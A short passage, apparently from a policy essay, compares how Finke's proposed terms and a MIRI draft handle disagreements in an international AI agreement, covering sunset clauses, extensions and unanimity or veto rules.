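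The rule for disagreements may matter as much as the conditions. Under Finke's terms, members that can't agree after five years may extend the agreement by two years, but otherwise it ends. A state that expects to win a race could therefore reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to end. Under the MIRI draft, the limits continue unless the whole executive council agrees to change them, so the United States or China could keep them in place by refusing. Finke suggests members could name a smaller group whose agreement would be enough. A lagging state would want to know before signing whether it belonged to that group.
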